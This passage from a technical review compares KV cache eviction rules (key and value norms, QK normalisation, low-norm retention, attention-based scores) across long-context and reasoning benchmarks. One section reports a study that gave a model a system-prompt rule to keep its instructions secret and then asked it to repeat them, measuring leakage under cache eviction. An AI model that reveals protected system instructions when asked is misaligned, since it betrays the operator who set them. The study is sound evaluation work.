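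Value norms may still rank tokens well despite their result, because KVCompose also uses its scores to divide cache space between layers. It pools scores from all layers and gives more space to the layers that score highest. If value vectors are longer in some layers, multiplying by their norms also shifts space toward those layers. Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, showed that this can do harm. In Mistral-7B, projected values covered a wider range in deeper layers, and pooling the raw scores across layers lowered the LongBench average from 42.96 to 41.14. Rescaling each layer's scores to sum to one before pooling raised it to 44.00.

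In a simpler comparison, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026, *DepthKV*) removed 60% of each layer's cache, ranking tokens by accumulated attention either alone or multiplied by the value norm. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly.

| Model and task | Full cache | Attention only | With L1 norm | With L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, HotpotQA | 55 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
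| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 72 | 47 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemma-7B, Qasper | 50 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper | 65 | 54 | 58 | 58 |

The value norm made almost no difference in three of the four rows. The four-point gain in the last row amounts to four questions, since the Qasper set had 100. Dividing the cache unevenly between layers mattered much more, raising Llama-3.1-8B's HotpotQA score from 47 to 67. However, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer gave each token one score for a whole layer, which could hide differences between heads.

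These effects are probably small because ordinary tokens in the same head have values of similar length, as Mudarisov and colleagues found. If one value is 20% longer than average and another is 20% shorter, including the norm can reverse the tokens' ranking by attention weight only when their weights differ by less than a factor of 1.5. Attention weights often differ by factors of hundreds. Akulov and colleagues don't say that the hundredfold range in KVCompose occurs among ordinary tokens within a head, so it may come largely from differences between layers and heads, or from the sinks.

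The order of a set of products depends on the ratios between their factors, not on the numerical range those factors cover. Attention weights of 0.0001 and 0.1, for example, are both small but differ by a factor of a thousand. This weakens one reason Mai and Kim give for arguing that attention can't stand in for contribution, which is that attention weights cover a much narrower numerical range than projected values.

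### Direction and the output projection

The length of a contribution also ignores whether it reinforces the other contributions or cancels them. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measured how far each contribution extends in the direction of the final output. If o is now the output after projection and ṽᵢ = vᵢW_O, a token's contribution weight within a head is

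cᵢ = aᵢ × |ṽᵢ|/|o| × cos(ṽᵢ, o)

These weights sum to one, like attention weights, but a token that works against the output gets a negative one.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by several such scores in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and set the projected values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero. If a score is good, zeroing the highest-ranked tokens should raise perplexity greatly and zeroing the lowest-ranked should barely change it. Attention alone did worst, attention times value norm did better, and the contribution weight, which they compared across all heads of a layer, did best. These results support using values more strongly than the eviction results do, but the test left every key in place. They also excluded sinks from the main test because zeroing them would have distorted the comparison.

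For eviction, the output projection might matter because W_O can shrink a long value or stretch a short one. Mai and Kim's rule multiplies the norm of the attention a token receives from the last 32 queries by |vᵢW_O|. They took this product from a theorem on approximating matrix multiplication, according to which sampling terms in proportion to it minimizes the expected error. Their rule keeps the top scorers instead of sampling, since random sampling scored only 36.48 on LongBench, compared with 44.00. With Mistral-7B and an average of 128 entries per head, they added the parts of the score one at a time:

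| Score | LongBench average |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 40.53 |
| Attention and value | 41.69 |
| Attention and projected value | 41.84 |

The value added 1.16 points and the projection only 0.15, which is weak support for their claim that the projection is essential. They also argue that projection puts scores from different heads on a common scale, so a rule can share cache space among them. On Llama-3.1-8B, sharing space across the model added 1.93 points with their full score and 0.74 with attention alone. They didn't run the same test with unprojected values, so the extra gain may come from the values rather than the projection.

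*DropKV* (2026) provides further evidence that projection may be unnecessary. Its score omits W_O, yet it beat CriticalKV, an earlier rule that includes W_O, by 3.3 to 7.3 points on RULER. The test used three models and 128,000-token prompts, with 95% of the cache removed. Because the two rules also differ in how they weight attention and select entries, the comparison shows that a score can work well without projection, but it doesn't show that projection is useless.

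Recent methods still use the plain value norm. Bouyahiaoui, Boutorh and colleagues (2026) rank tokens in *SELKV* by attention times the L2 norm of the value, but they don't test the value term separately. Shijo and Yoshihama add the log of the value norm to 0.1 times their prediction of a token's log attention, and they also exempt the first tokens from the score.

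## Models in which key norms carry a different signal or none

Most of the evidence that short keys attract attention comes from Llama models, which put no limit on how long a key can be. Some newer open models rescale their keys, add a fixed vector to them or don't store them at all, so a key's norm can mean something different or nothing in those models.

### QK normalisation

If queries and keys grow very long during training, the attention logits become extreme and training can fail. QK normalisation prevents this by bringing every query and key to a standard size before the model compares them. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, set out the usual steps. For a key k with d entries, the model first computes the root mean square of the entries:

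S(k) = √((k₁² + … + k_d²)/d + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The model then divides each entry by S(k) and multiplies it by a learned number called a gain:

k̂ⱼ = γⱼ kⱼ / S(k)

Ignoring ε, S(k) is the L2 norm of k divided by √d, so dividing a key by S(k) gives it length √d, or about 11.3 when d is 128. If all the gains equal g, every key in the head has length g√d, and ranking the keys by norm is meaningless.

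In practice the model learns a separate gain for each entry, so some variation returns. Suppose keys have two entries, with gains of 2 and 0.5:

| Key | Original length | After dividing by S(k) | After the gains | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 1) | 3.16 | (1.34, 0.45) | (2.68, 0.22) | 2.69 |
| B = (30, 10) | 31.62 | (1.34, 0.45) | (2.68, 0.22) | 2.69 |
| C = (1, 3) | 3.16 | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.67) | 1.12 |

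B starts out ten times as long as A, but the two become identical. C starts out as long as A and ends up less than half as long, because it points mainly along the entry with the low gain. The final length thus depends only on the key's original direction, and it could correlate with attention only if queries happen to favor or avoid the high-gain entries. Rotary position encoding comes afterward and preserves length, so one would measure this final length in the cache.

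Wang, Xie and Ji (2026), in *MLAfication*, describe QK normalisation as widely adopted and work with two models that use it, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMo-2 also uses it. *MLAfication* lists several open model families that use multi-head latent attention (MLA), including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5. An MLA model caches one compressed vector per token, plus a small positional part, instead of a full key for each head. Ranking tokens by key norm would require reconstructing the keys first, and evicting a cache entry would remove the token from every head in the layer.

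### One constant in place of each key's scale

Dividing each key by its own S(k) made it hard for Wang and colleagues to convert Qwen3 models to MLA. They replaced S(k) with a constant for each key-value head in each layer, equal to its average over a set of sample texts, and then trained the altered parameters to match the original model. The converted Qwen3-8B, with a 44% smaller cache, scored 30.83 on LongBench, compared with 30.96 for the original.

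This result concerns the scale of keys before normalisation, not the norms that an eviction rule would read from the cache of an ordinary Qwen3 model. Dividing by a constant preserves the relative lengths that keys had before normalisation. If a token's S(k) is half the average, its key is half as long as in the original model.

The high score could mean that S(k) varies little between tokens, or that the retraining compensated for the change. Retraining can compensate for a lot, since Qwen3-8B still scored 30.60 after Wang and colleagues deleted the normalisation of keys and retrained the model. The constant mattered much more on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scored 31.36 with it and 21.95 without it.

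They also report that the average S(k) in one head of Qwen3-8B stayed between 0.8185 and 0.8305 as texts grew from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The average is therefore a stable number to use, but individual tokens could still differ greatly from it.

### Key biases

Qwen2.5 models don't use QK normalisation, but they add a learned vector b, called a bias, to every key in a head. Without rotary position encoding, this would have no effect on attention:

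q·(k + b) = q·k + q·b

Adding the same bias to every key adds the same term to all of a query's attention scores, so the softmax cancels it, but the key norms can still change. For example, the keys (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have length 5. Adding a bias of (100, 0) changes their lengths to 103.1 and 97.1, yet every query still divides its attention between them as before. With rotary encoding, the extra term varies with the distance between query and key, so the bias does affect attention, but the effect doesn't depend on what the key's token is. Some of the variation in key norms in a model with such a bias may therefore reflect only how each key lines up with the bias.

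Godey and colleagues suspect that the bias explains why Q-Filters, their rule based on the average query's direction, did less well on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The bias may make their description of the directions of queries and keys inaccurate, though the rule still gave lower perplexity than its competitors on that model. They also think QK normalisation can explain why their first experiments with OLMo-2 failed, but they tested neither explanation.

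QK normalisation is an incomplete explanation for OLMo-2. It standardises the length of keys but lets them point in different directions, so their projections still differ. Shijo and Yoshihama's fitted direction predicted attention about as well in two Qwen3 models, which use QK normalisation, as in two Llama models. Normalisation therefore doesn't rule out ranking keys by a shared direction, although the average query may be the wrong direction to use.

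### Low-norm retention on Qwen3

Yang and colleagues tested low-norm retention on LongBench with three Qwen3 models and two older ones. The table gives average scores with half the cache removed. SnapKV ranks tokens by attention, while KeyDiff ranks them using only the direction of their keys.

| Model | Full cache | Low-norm retention | KeyDiff | SnapKV | First and recent tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
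| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.72 | 42.73 | 46.18 | 43.90 | 37.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.18 | 36.81 | 42.53 | 41.21 | 35.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.63 | 31.44 | 35.49 | 44.48 | 37.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.48 | 35.72 | 39.01 | 45.36 | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.41 | 41.23 | 41.32 | 48.48 | – |

Keeping the tokens with the lowest key norms lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 7% and the Qwen3 models' scores by 18% to 33%. On Qwen3-4B, this method did worse than keeping only the first and most recent tokens. *TriAttention* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B, which scored 35.1 with low-norm retention, 39.4 with the first and most recent tokens, and 47.2 with the full cache.

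In an appendix, Yang and colleagues describe the rule as favoring large norms, the reverse of the original. But they also say they ran every competing method with its original default settings. The Llama score supports this, because keeping high-norm keys had brought Llama-3.1-8B close to zero on LongBench in the 2024 experiment.

Yang and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3-8B with 118 multiple-choice questions about texts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The model scored 44.5% with the full cache, 31.9% with half of it removed and 16.8% with 90% removed, which is below the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

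Key norms in Qwen3 are probably not empty, however. The results in *TriAttention* for individual tasks show low-norm retention well ahead on some and far behind on others:

| Task, Qwen3-8B with half the cache removed | Full cache | Low-norm retention | First and recent tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the passage that a summary describes | 91.8 | 79.1 | 55.2 |
| Questions about one document (MultiFieldQA) | 55.3 | 40.3 | 31.2 |
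| Questions that combine several passages (HotpotQA) | 62.8 | 29.2 | 46.5 |
| Code completion (LCC) | 64.9 | 31.7 | 64.7 |

Code completion depends heavily on the last few lines, which low-norm retention doesn't protect. Llama-3.1-8B's score on this task also fell in Yang and colleagues' tests, from 53.5 to 33.1, so the loss isn't specific to Qwen3. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B lost only about three points on HotpotQA. The high score for finding passages suggests that norms still carry some information, but neither paper compares low-norm retention with random removal, which might also have preserved enough of each passage.

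KeyDiff ignores key length, yet it also did much worse on Qwen3, so part of the cause must be something that hurts both rules. KeyDiff beat low-norm retention by 3.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.3 on Qwen3-8B and only 0.1 on Qwen3-14B. If QK normalisation had merely erased the information in key lengths, low-norm retention should have fallen much further behind KeyDiff on Qwen3. One candidate for the shared cause is the angle between the average query and the average key, which Chen and colleagues found to be close to 90 degrees in Qwen3 8B. A cleaner test of the effect of normalisation would apply low-norm retention to two models that differ only in whether they use QK normalisation.

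Evidence on Gemma 3 is more limited. *Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) tested rules for compressing prompts on Gemma3-12B, but only those that had done best in a preliminary round on RULER, and low-norm retention wasn't one of them.

### Long or short keys at the start of a text

Measurements of Qwen models seem to conflict on whether the first tokens have long or short keys. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* argues that longer keys matter more, and in its Qwen2.5-7B run the average key norm peaks at the first few positions, which hold the opening marker and the header of the system prompt. But Wong and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the attention sinks at the start of a text had shorter keys than other tokens.

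The claim that keys with larger norms matter more is based only on the formula for the logit, not on measured attention. The remaining disagreement about key norms could come from averaging.

Each point on the paper's plot averages 112 keys, one for each of four key-value heads in 28 layers. Across all keys, the norms have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 100, so a small number of very long keys must dominate. Because average norms differ 17-fold between layers, one layer can outweigh many others. Suppose the first token's key is half as long as the others in 27 layers, but longer in one layer where all the keys are huge:

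| | Norm of the first key | Norm of the other keys |
|---|---|---|
| In each of 27 layers | 10 | 20 |
| In the remaining layer | 900 | 500 |
| Average over 28 layers | 41.8 | 37.1 |

The first key is longer on average, although it is shorter in nearly every layer. Wong and colleagues compared tokens within each layer, which avoids this problem, so both sets of measurements could be correct. The peak might also come from early layers, where sinks have not yet formed, or from the key biases. The two models also differ in size, and the figures for Qwen2.5-7B come from a single short prompt and its reply, which total 193 tokens.

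One could settle the matter by dividing each key's norm in Qwen2.5-7B by the median for its layer and head, then comparing this ratio with the attention the token receives. If the first token's ratio is below 1 in most heads where it is a sink, averaging created the conflict. If it is above 1, this model's sinks have high-norm keys, and keeping only the lowest-norm keys would tend to evict them.

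### A score that rises with key norm

The eviction rule in *TriAttention* gives extra credit to long keys, which looks like the opposite of low-norm retention. It scores keys separately in each of the pairs of entries that rotary encoding rotates. For one pair, let q and k be the two-entry parts of a query and a key, and let E stand for the average over many queries. The score is the sum of two terms:

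|E[q]| |k| cos φ + (1 − R) E[|q|] |k|

Here φ is the angle between the average query and the key, after allowing for the distance between the tokens. R is |E[q]| / E[|q|], which is 1 if all queries point the same way and 0 if they are spread evenly. The left-hand term predicts the logit from the average query, and the right-hand term allows for queries that differ from that average. Substituting R E[|q|] for |E[q]| gives

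E[|q|] |k| (R cos φ + 1 − R)

A longer key therefore scores higher only if cos φ is greater than −(1 − R)/R. When R is 0.95, this limit is about −0.05, so if two keys point even slightly away from the average query (cos φ below −0.05), the longer one scores lower. Low-norm retention works in this situation. When R is 0.5, the limit is −1, and a longer key never scores lower. In Qwen3-8B, R is above 0.95 in about 85% of heads, so credit for length is usually a small correction.

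The correction can be useful even though Qwen3-8B uses QK normalisation, because keys with the same total length can divide it differently among the pairs. For example, a key with lengths of 3 and 4 in two pairs and a key with lengths of 5 and 0 both have a total length of 5, but with equal weights their norm terms would be in the ratio 7 to 5.

The method of Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou shows why longer keys can deserve credit at all. They assume that future queries follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how the queries vary around the mean. The expected weight of a key before the softmax divides by the total is then

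E[exp(q·k/√d)] = exp(μ·k/√d + kᵀΣk/(2d))

The term with μ can be positive or negative. The term with Σ is never negative, and it quadruples when the key's length doubles, because an unusual query can give a long key a very large logit. Suppose d is 128, the variance of the queries along the key's direction is 1, and two keys have lengths of 5 and 10. If the average query's projection on both keys is −5, the exponents are −2.1 and −4.0, so the short key gets more weight. If the projection is 0, the exponents are 0.1 and 0.4, so the long key gets more.

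This may help explain why low-norm retention does poorly on Qwen3-8B. If the model's average query is nearly at right angles to its typical key, short keys lose most of their advantage. But QK normalisation also limits how much key lengths can differ, and the formula describes an average over queries rather than the specific query used to retrieve a particular fact.

The evidence that TriAttention's norm term helps is modest. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on 30 competition math problems, with eight attempts at each and a cache of about 2,048 entries. Accuracy fell from 42.1% with the full rule to 18.8% with the norm term alone. In a separate comparison, removing the norm term from the full rule lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 40.4%, or about 13 of 240 answers. The full rule's accuracy differed by 3.7 points between the two comparisons, so much of the apparent benefit could be noise.

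## Tests on instructions and reasoning, including the reversed rule

Most of the tests so far ask a model to find something in a long text and use it in a short answer. Instruction following and long reasoning use the cache differently, because several instructions can apply to the same reply and a model reasoning at length must keep using text it has just written. Low-norm retention does much worse on both than on needle and passkey tests, even in Llama models, where the link between short keys and attention is best established.

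### Following several instructions

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction rules on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B: low-norm retention, three attention-based rules (H2O, SnapKV and TOVA) and the position-based Streaming-LLM. The 541 prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a request to reply in a particular language. The rules evicted entries only from the instructions, before the model began its reply.

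Some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. Under Streaming-LLM, for example, the models nearly always obeyed language instructions when few cache entries had been removed, but compliance fell quickly as more were removed. Chen and colleagues suggest that an instruction may depend on a few tokens that are hard to replace, or that the rule may remove more entries from one instruction than from another.

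To separate these causes, the researchers put two instructions in a system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation. One was an IFEval task. The other told the model not to disclose its instructions and to refuse if anyone asked for them. The researchers then asked the model to repeat its instructions and measured how much of the task's text appeared in the reply. A high overlap meant that the model had not followed the second instruction. The overlap rose as they removed more of the cache, then fell when they removed a very high share, because by then the model had lost the task as well and could not repeat it. A low overlap at that point therefore does not show that the model followed the second instruction.

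Streaming-LLM, SnapKV and H2O all kept more of whichever instruction came last. Of the five rules, low-norm retention came closest to removing equal shares of both instructions, keeping slightly more of the earlier one. Yet with low-norm retention, the model followed instructions much worse than with the other rules and often repeated its instructions.

Even removal is no sign of a good choice, since random removal would also take about the same share from each instruction. Take the instruction "Reply in French and do not use any commas", and suppose a head has room for four of its nine words. It could keep "French", "not", "use" and "commas", or it could keep "in", "and", "do" and "any". Both choices remove five words, but only the first leaves the head with the content of the instruction. (Real models are more forgiving, because later tokens can absorb some of what earlier ones said.)

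Chen and colleagues conclude that low-norm retention evicts the wrong tokens. To test this idea more generally, they made every rule keep one hand-picked phrase, the part that forbids disclosure and gives the wording of the refusal. Each rule then evicted more entries elsewhere to keep the total share removed the same. In a second test, they made each rule remove equal shares from the two instructions. They scored each change by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the fall in overlap. The table gives the improvement in percentage points, averaged over removal shares between 40% and 70%.

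| Rule | Phrase kept, Llama3 8B | Phrase kept, Qwen2.5 14B | Equal shares, Llama3 8B | Equal shares, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming-LLM | 19.6 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 18.3 |
| SnapKV | 5.1 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| TOVA | 2.8 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| H2O | 2.0 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Low-norm retention | 0.1 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Equal shares helped Streaming-LLM most, as expected given that its bias was among the strongest, and did little for low-norm retention, which was already nearly even. Keeping the phrase helped low-norm retention on Qwen2.5 14B, which supports the idea that the rule had been evicting words the model needed. On Llama3 8B the gain was indistinguishable from zero. The rule may already have kept the phrase there, or the phrase may have been useless without the text around it. The rule may plausibly have kept the wrong tokens on Llama3, but this experiment doesn't confirm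 it. A random baseline would have helped here too, by showing whether selecting tokens by key norm did worse than chance.

### The reversed rule on grade-school math

If keeping short keys works badly outside retrieval, keeping long ones might work better. Yadla tested such a rule in work listed for the ICLR conference in 2026. The rule averages the norm of each token's key across attention heads, then keeps the tokens with the highest averages along with the most recent ones. Yadla tested it on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, mainly with GSM8K.

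The cache budgets ranged from 256 to 2,048 entries, but all the texts were shorter than 512 tokens. At budgets of 512 and above, the rule therefore never evicted anything, and its scores were identical to those of the full cache. At 256, the only budget that tested the rule, the model answered 5% of the problems correctly with the rule and 25% with a sliding window of recent tokens in the style of Streaming-LLM.

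Yadla describes this budget of 256 tokens as an 87.5% reduction, which is correct relative to the largest budget of 2,048. But a text of at most 511 tokens loses at most 255 of them, or just under 50%, so the rule failed at a much milder level of eviction than 87.5%.

The result is weak evidence on whether short or long keys matter more, because no version kept the shortest keys. The sliding window also differs from the rule in more than how it treats norms. Streaming-LLM normally keeps the main attention sink, while a preference for long keys tends to evict sinks. The 20-point gap could come from the sinks, the larger number of recent tokens in the window, or both. Yadla favors recency as the explanation.

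Averaging key norms across heads also lets heads with long keys dominate the ranking. Suppose token A has key norms of 4 and 40 in two heads, and token B has norms of 8 and 30. The averages are 22 and 19, so A ranks higher, although its key is only half as long as B's in the first head. The 2024 experiment instead ranked tokens separately in each head. Yadla's result is therefore not a clean test of the opposite rule, and it doesn't show that keeping low-norm tokens is the right rule.

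### Low-norm retention during long reasoning

*Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) tested low-norm retention on GSM8K and seven other reasoning benchmarks. With the same budget of 256 entries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 53% of the GSM8K problems under low-norm retention and 75% under Streaming-LLM, compared with 88% with its full cache. These scores aren't directly comparable with Yadla's because the models differ, but in both studies a rule based on recency beat one based on key norm, whether the norm rule favored low or high norms.

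Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually answers after a few steps. The other four models were reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The prompts in these tests are short, so most of the cache is the model's own text, and the rules have to keep evicting entries while the model writes. Liu and colleagues limited each reply to 2,048 tokens. SnapKV normally evicts only from the prompt, so they modified it to choose again which entries to keep after every 128 tokens of the reply. The table gives accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a budget of 512 entries.

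| Benchmark | Full cache | Low-norm retention | First and recent tokens only | H2O | SnapKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 70% | 28% | 56% | 61% | 72% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 46% | 6% | 29% | 36% | 41% |
| FOLIO (formal logic) | 47% | 21% | 9% | 46% | 46% |
| ReClor (logical reading) | 51% | 10% | 6% | 38% | 51% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75% | 66% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
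| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 74% | 70% | 56% | 79% | 68% |

Low-norm retention failed badly at math, but it beat the rule that keeps only the first and recent tokens on all four other benchmarks. This is probably because that rule loses the question once the reasoning runs past 512 tokens, whereas low-norm retention can keep parts of it. The advantage on commonsense questions doesn't hold for every model. With the same budget, Nemotron-Nano-8B scored higher under low-norm retention on StrategyQA (76% against 69%) but slightly lower on CommonsenseQA (46% against 50%). As with LongBench, a model can answer many of these questions from its training.

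On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote an average of 1,727 tokens per reply with its full cache and 2,001 under low-norm retention. The limit was 2,048 tokens, so most replies under low-norm retention must have reached it or come close. Liu and colleagues print one such reply, to a problem about trading stickers and buttons. The model keeps restating that a large button is worth three small stickers and never reaches an answer.

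Low-norm retention could cause this kind of loop because it doesn't protect recent tokens. Suppose key norms don't depend on position, and a head with room for 512 entries has processed 2,000 tokens. The cache then holds the 512 shortest keys so far. A new token stays only if its key is shorter than the longest of these, and the chance of that is about 512/2,000, or 26%. In any one head, about three-quarters of the sentence the model has just written would be gone, including digits it needs for the next step. With a budget of 128, a new token's chance of staying is about 6%. This chance falls as the reasoning gets longer, because the cache fills up with ever shorter keys.

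The loops may have another cause. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models get stuck in repetitive loops when a rule evicts the few entries with abnormally large values. Low-norm retention ignores values, so it could well evict some of these entries. The finding supports keeping long value vectors, but it is not evidence for keeping long keys.

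Liu and colleagues prefer an explanation based on attention. When they measured how much eviction changed each head's attention on GSM8K, low-norm retention caused the largest change, followed by Streaming-LLM, H2O and SnapKV. Average accuracy was lowest for low-norm retention and rose in the same order. Key norm was therefore a worse stand-in for attention than position alone when these models were reasoning.

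They also argue that attention-based rules succeed because these rules keep more of a problem's critical words, such as names and quantities. But with a budget of 128 entries on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SnapKV and low-norm retention both kept 68.11% of the critical words, yet the model solved 72% of the GSM8K problems under SnapKV and none under low-norm retention. The share of critical words kept, by this measure, doesn't explain that difference.

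Two later studies allowed longer reasoning and larger caches. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 with replies of up to about 4,000 tokens.

| Cache budget | Low-norm retention | First and recent tokens only | KeyDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 entries | 5.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| About 1,000 entries | 24.6% | 49.0% | 45.8% |
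| About 2,000 entries | 43.6% | 52.8% | 53.2% |

The model scored 52.4% with its full cache. The 5.2% in the first row agrees closely with the 5% that Liu and colleagues found for the same model with 512 entries, so the failure doesn't depend on their shorter limit on replies. Kim and Park also used AIME25, a set of 30 harder competition problems, with replies of up to 32,000 tokens. The model solved nine of them with its full cache and eight under low-norm retention with a budget of a quarter of the maximum length. With a budget of an eighth, it solved four under low-norm retention and eight when the cache kept the first and recent tokens instead.

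Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Jacap*, tested Nemotron-7B on AIME25 with five rules for choosing which cache entries to keep. Low-norm retention scored lowest at every budget: 0% with 2,048 entries, 3% with 4,096, 27% with 8,192 and 57% with 16,384. KeyDiff scored 33% with 4,096 entries and 53% with 8,192.

In reasoning, the choice of which tokens to keep may matter less than these gaps suggest. *Random Attention* (2026) concludes that ranking tokens by importance "contributes almost nothing" there, except when the text states a fact only once, which seldom happens in reasoning. If that is right, low-norm retention must fail because it discards something that cruder rules keep, probably recent tokens, rather than because it lacks a good ranking.

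### The case for norms as a cheap signal

Jiang and colleagues read the evidence more favorably. In their July 2026 survey, they advise against judging a token's importance by attention alone and describe the norms of keys and values as "strong and low-overhead signals". They ran no experiments of their own, but cite two papers from 2024, the original by Devoto and colleagues and the work on Value-Aware Token Pruning. The latter supports value norms only as an addition to attention and doesn't show that key norm works by itself.

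The claim of low overhead is well supported. On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues measured 27 to 28 tokens per second under low-norm retention, depending on the budget, compared with 23 to 26 under H2O. The full cache was faster than either, at 31, because these texts are too short for eviction to save much time. But the time a reply takes also depends on its length. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B generated 13% more tokens under low-norm retention than under H2O, which would more than cancel the speed advantage at two of the four budgets.

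The strength of the signal depends on the model and the task. Keeping low-norm tokens did very well on RULER with Llama 3.1-8B when the researchers also protected the first token and the 128 most recent ones. The rule alone ignores recency, and this setup compensates for that. The result is the best support for the survey's view, though the survey also warns that eviction can drop rare but critical tokens, such as an exception clause in a contract, while average scores remain high.

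### Tasks that suit a score fixed in advance

LongBench results for Llama-3.1-8B, broken down by task, show which uses of a document the rule can handle. Yang and colleagues report these scores under low-norm retention:

| Task | Full cache | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of government reports | 35.2 | 32.2 | 28.7 |
| Summaries of meetings | 25.3 | 24.3 | 22.8 |
| Questions that combine several passages (HotpotQA) | 59.0 | 55.7 | 47.5 |
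| Finding the passage that a summary describes | 100.0 | 87.5 | 52.5 |
| Code completion (LCC) | 53.5 | 33.1 | 27.2 |

Summaries suffer least when tokens are dropped from the cache, probably because a long report repeats its main points and the scoring gives credit for partial overlap. Finding a passage holds up fairly well with half the cache gone, since a passage contains many clues and the model needs only some of them. Finding a passkey in repetitive filler is easier still. Code completion, lists of instructions, needles among decoys and step-by-step math suffer most, and losing a few particular tokens can ruin the answer.

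This pattern could arise because a key's norm is fixed before the model sees any question. Suppose a document contains ten facts of the same form, the cache has room for four, and a user is equally likely to ask about any of the ten. A fixed score keeps the same four facts whatever the question, so the model can answer at most 40% of the questions from its cache. In the passkey test, there is only one unusual fact, so the score only has to separate it from the filler. When a prompt contains several instructions, the model may need all of them. If each of five instructions has an independent 90% chance of staying in the cache, the chance that all five stay is only 59%.

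In reasoning, an intermediate result may be essential for the next two lines and useless after that. H2O and the modified SnapKV update their scores as new queries arrive, so they can keep such a result while the model is using it. Low-norm retention scores the result only once, when the model writes it.

But a fixed score can't be the whole explanation. In the system-prompt tests by Chen and colleagues, all five rules were applied before the user's request arrived, and low-norm retention still did worst at following instructions. KeyDiff doesn't use queries either, yet it scored 45.8% on MATH-500 with about 1,000 entries, against 24.6% for low-norm retention. Repeating the math tests with a protected window of recent tokens added to low-norm retention would show how much of its failure comes from losing the text the model has just written, and how much from ranking the older text badly.

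## What removing cache entries can show about what a model uses

Devoto and colleagues concluded from their removal results that entries with low key norms are "critical to generating the correct answer and thus contain important information". The experiment directly supports the claim that these entries are critical to the answer, but the claim that they contain important information is an inference that can be wrong for several reasons.

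These results concern groups of entries. Models failed without the low-norm entries, so those entries were necessary as a group, and models mostly succeeded with only those entries, so the group was nearly sufficient. Neither finding extends to individual tokens in the group. The passkey prompt, for example, states the number twice. A model might answer correctly if either copy were removed but fail if both were, so a test that removed one copy at a time would wrongly suggest that the model needed neither.

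### Lost content and shifted attention

Evicting a token removes its content and also redistributes its attention weight among the remaining tokens. Attention sinks show that this redistribution alone can ruin a model's output.

Replacing a token's value while leaving its key in place separates the effect of removing its content from the effect of reweighting the other tokens. Suppose a token has attention weight a and value v, and the head's output is o. Replacing v with o, which adds nothing new to the average, changes the output by a(o − v). Evicting the token changes the output in the same direction, but by 1/(1 − a) times as much. At a weight of 0.9, eviction therefore has ten times the effect, and the difference comes entirely from the reweighting.

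Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, replaced cached keys, cached values or both with those from another prompt. If the weights change from a to a′ and each value changes by ε, the change in the head's output is

Σ(a′ᵢ − aᵢ)vᵢ + Σaᵢεᵢ + Σ(a′ᵢ − aᵢ)εᵢ

When an edit changes both keys and values, the change in the attention output is the sum of a key effect, a value effect and an interaction between the two. For example, suppose tokens A and B each get half the attention and have values of 4 and 0. If an edit lowers A's weight to 0.1 and raises its value to 10, the key effect is −1.6, the value effect is 3 and the interaction is −2.4, so the output falls by 1. Without the interaction, one would predict a rise of 1.4. In two small Qwen2.5 models, predictions of the change in the answer were more than nine times less accurate in every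 setting when they left out the interaction. Separate tests of keys and values are still informative, but one can't simply add up their results.

*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models choose between equally valid numbers, compared the effects of swapping cached keys and values between runs. The researchers edited how a model processed one token, which changed that token's cached keys and values in layers 30 to 35. Swapping all of these entries reproduced the other run's continuation exactly. Swapping only the values moved the result about 54% of the way, and swapping only the keys moved it about 14%, so in this case the content of the entries mattered more than the attention they received.

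No one appears to have replaced the value vectors of low-norm tokens other than sinks. If replacing them left accuracy high but evicting the same entries made it collapse, the model would depend on the attention those tokens absorb rather than on their value vectors.

### What later tokens copy during prefill

If an entry is evicted after prefill, every later token in the prompt has already had a chance to read it. Suppose the prompt is "The meeting is in Oslo. Pack a coat, because it is cold there." The cached entries for "there" may contain information about Oslo. If the model still names the city after "Oslo" is evicted, it may have used the original entry while reading the prompt. Wang and Liu (2026) note in *Memory as a Cache* that a cached entry depends on the entire text before it. To get the cache the model would have had without a passage, one must recompute everything after that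 passage.

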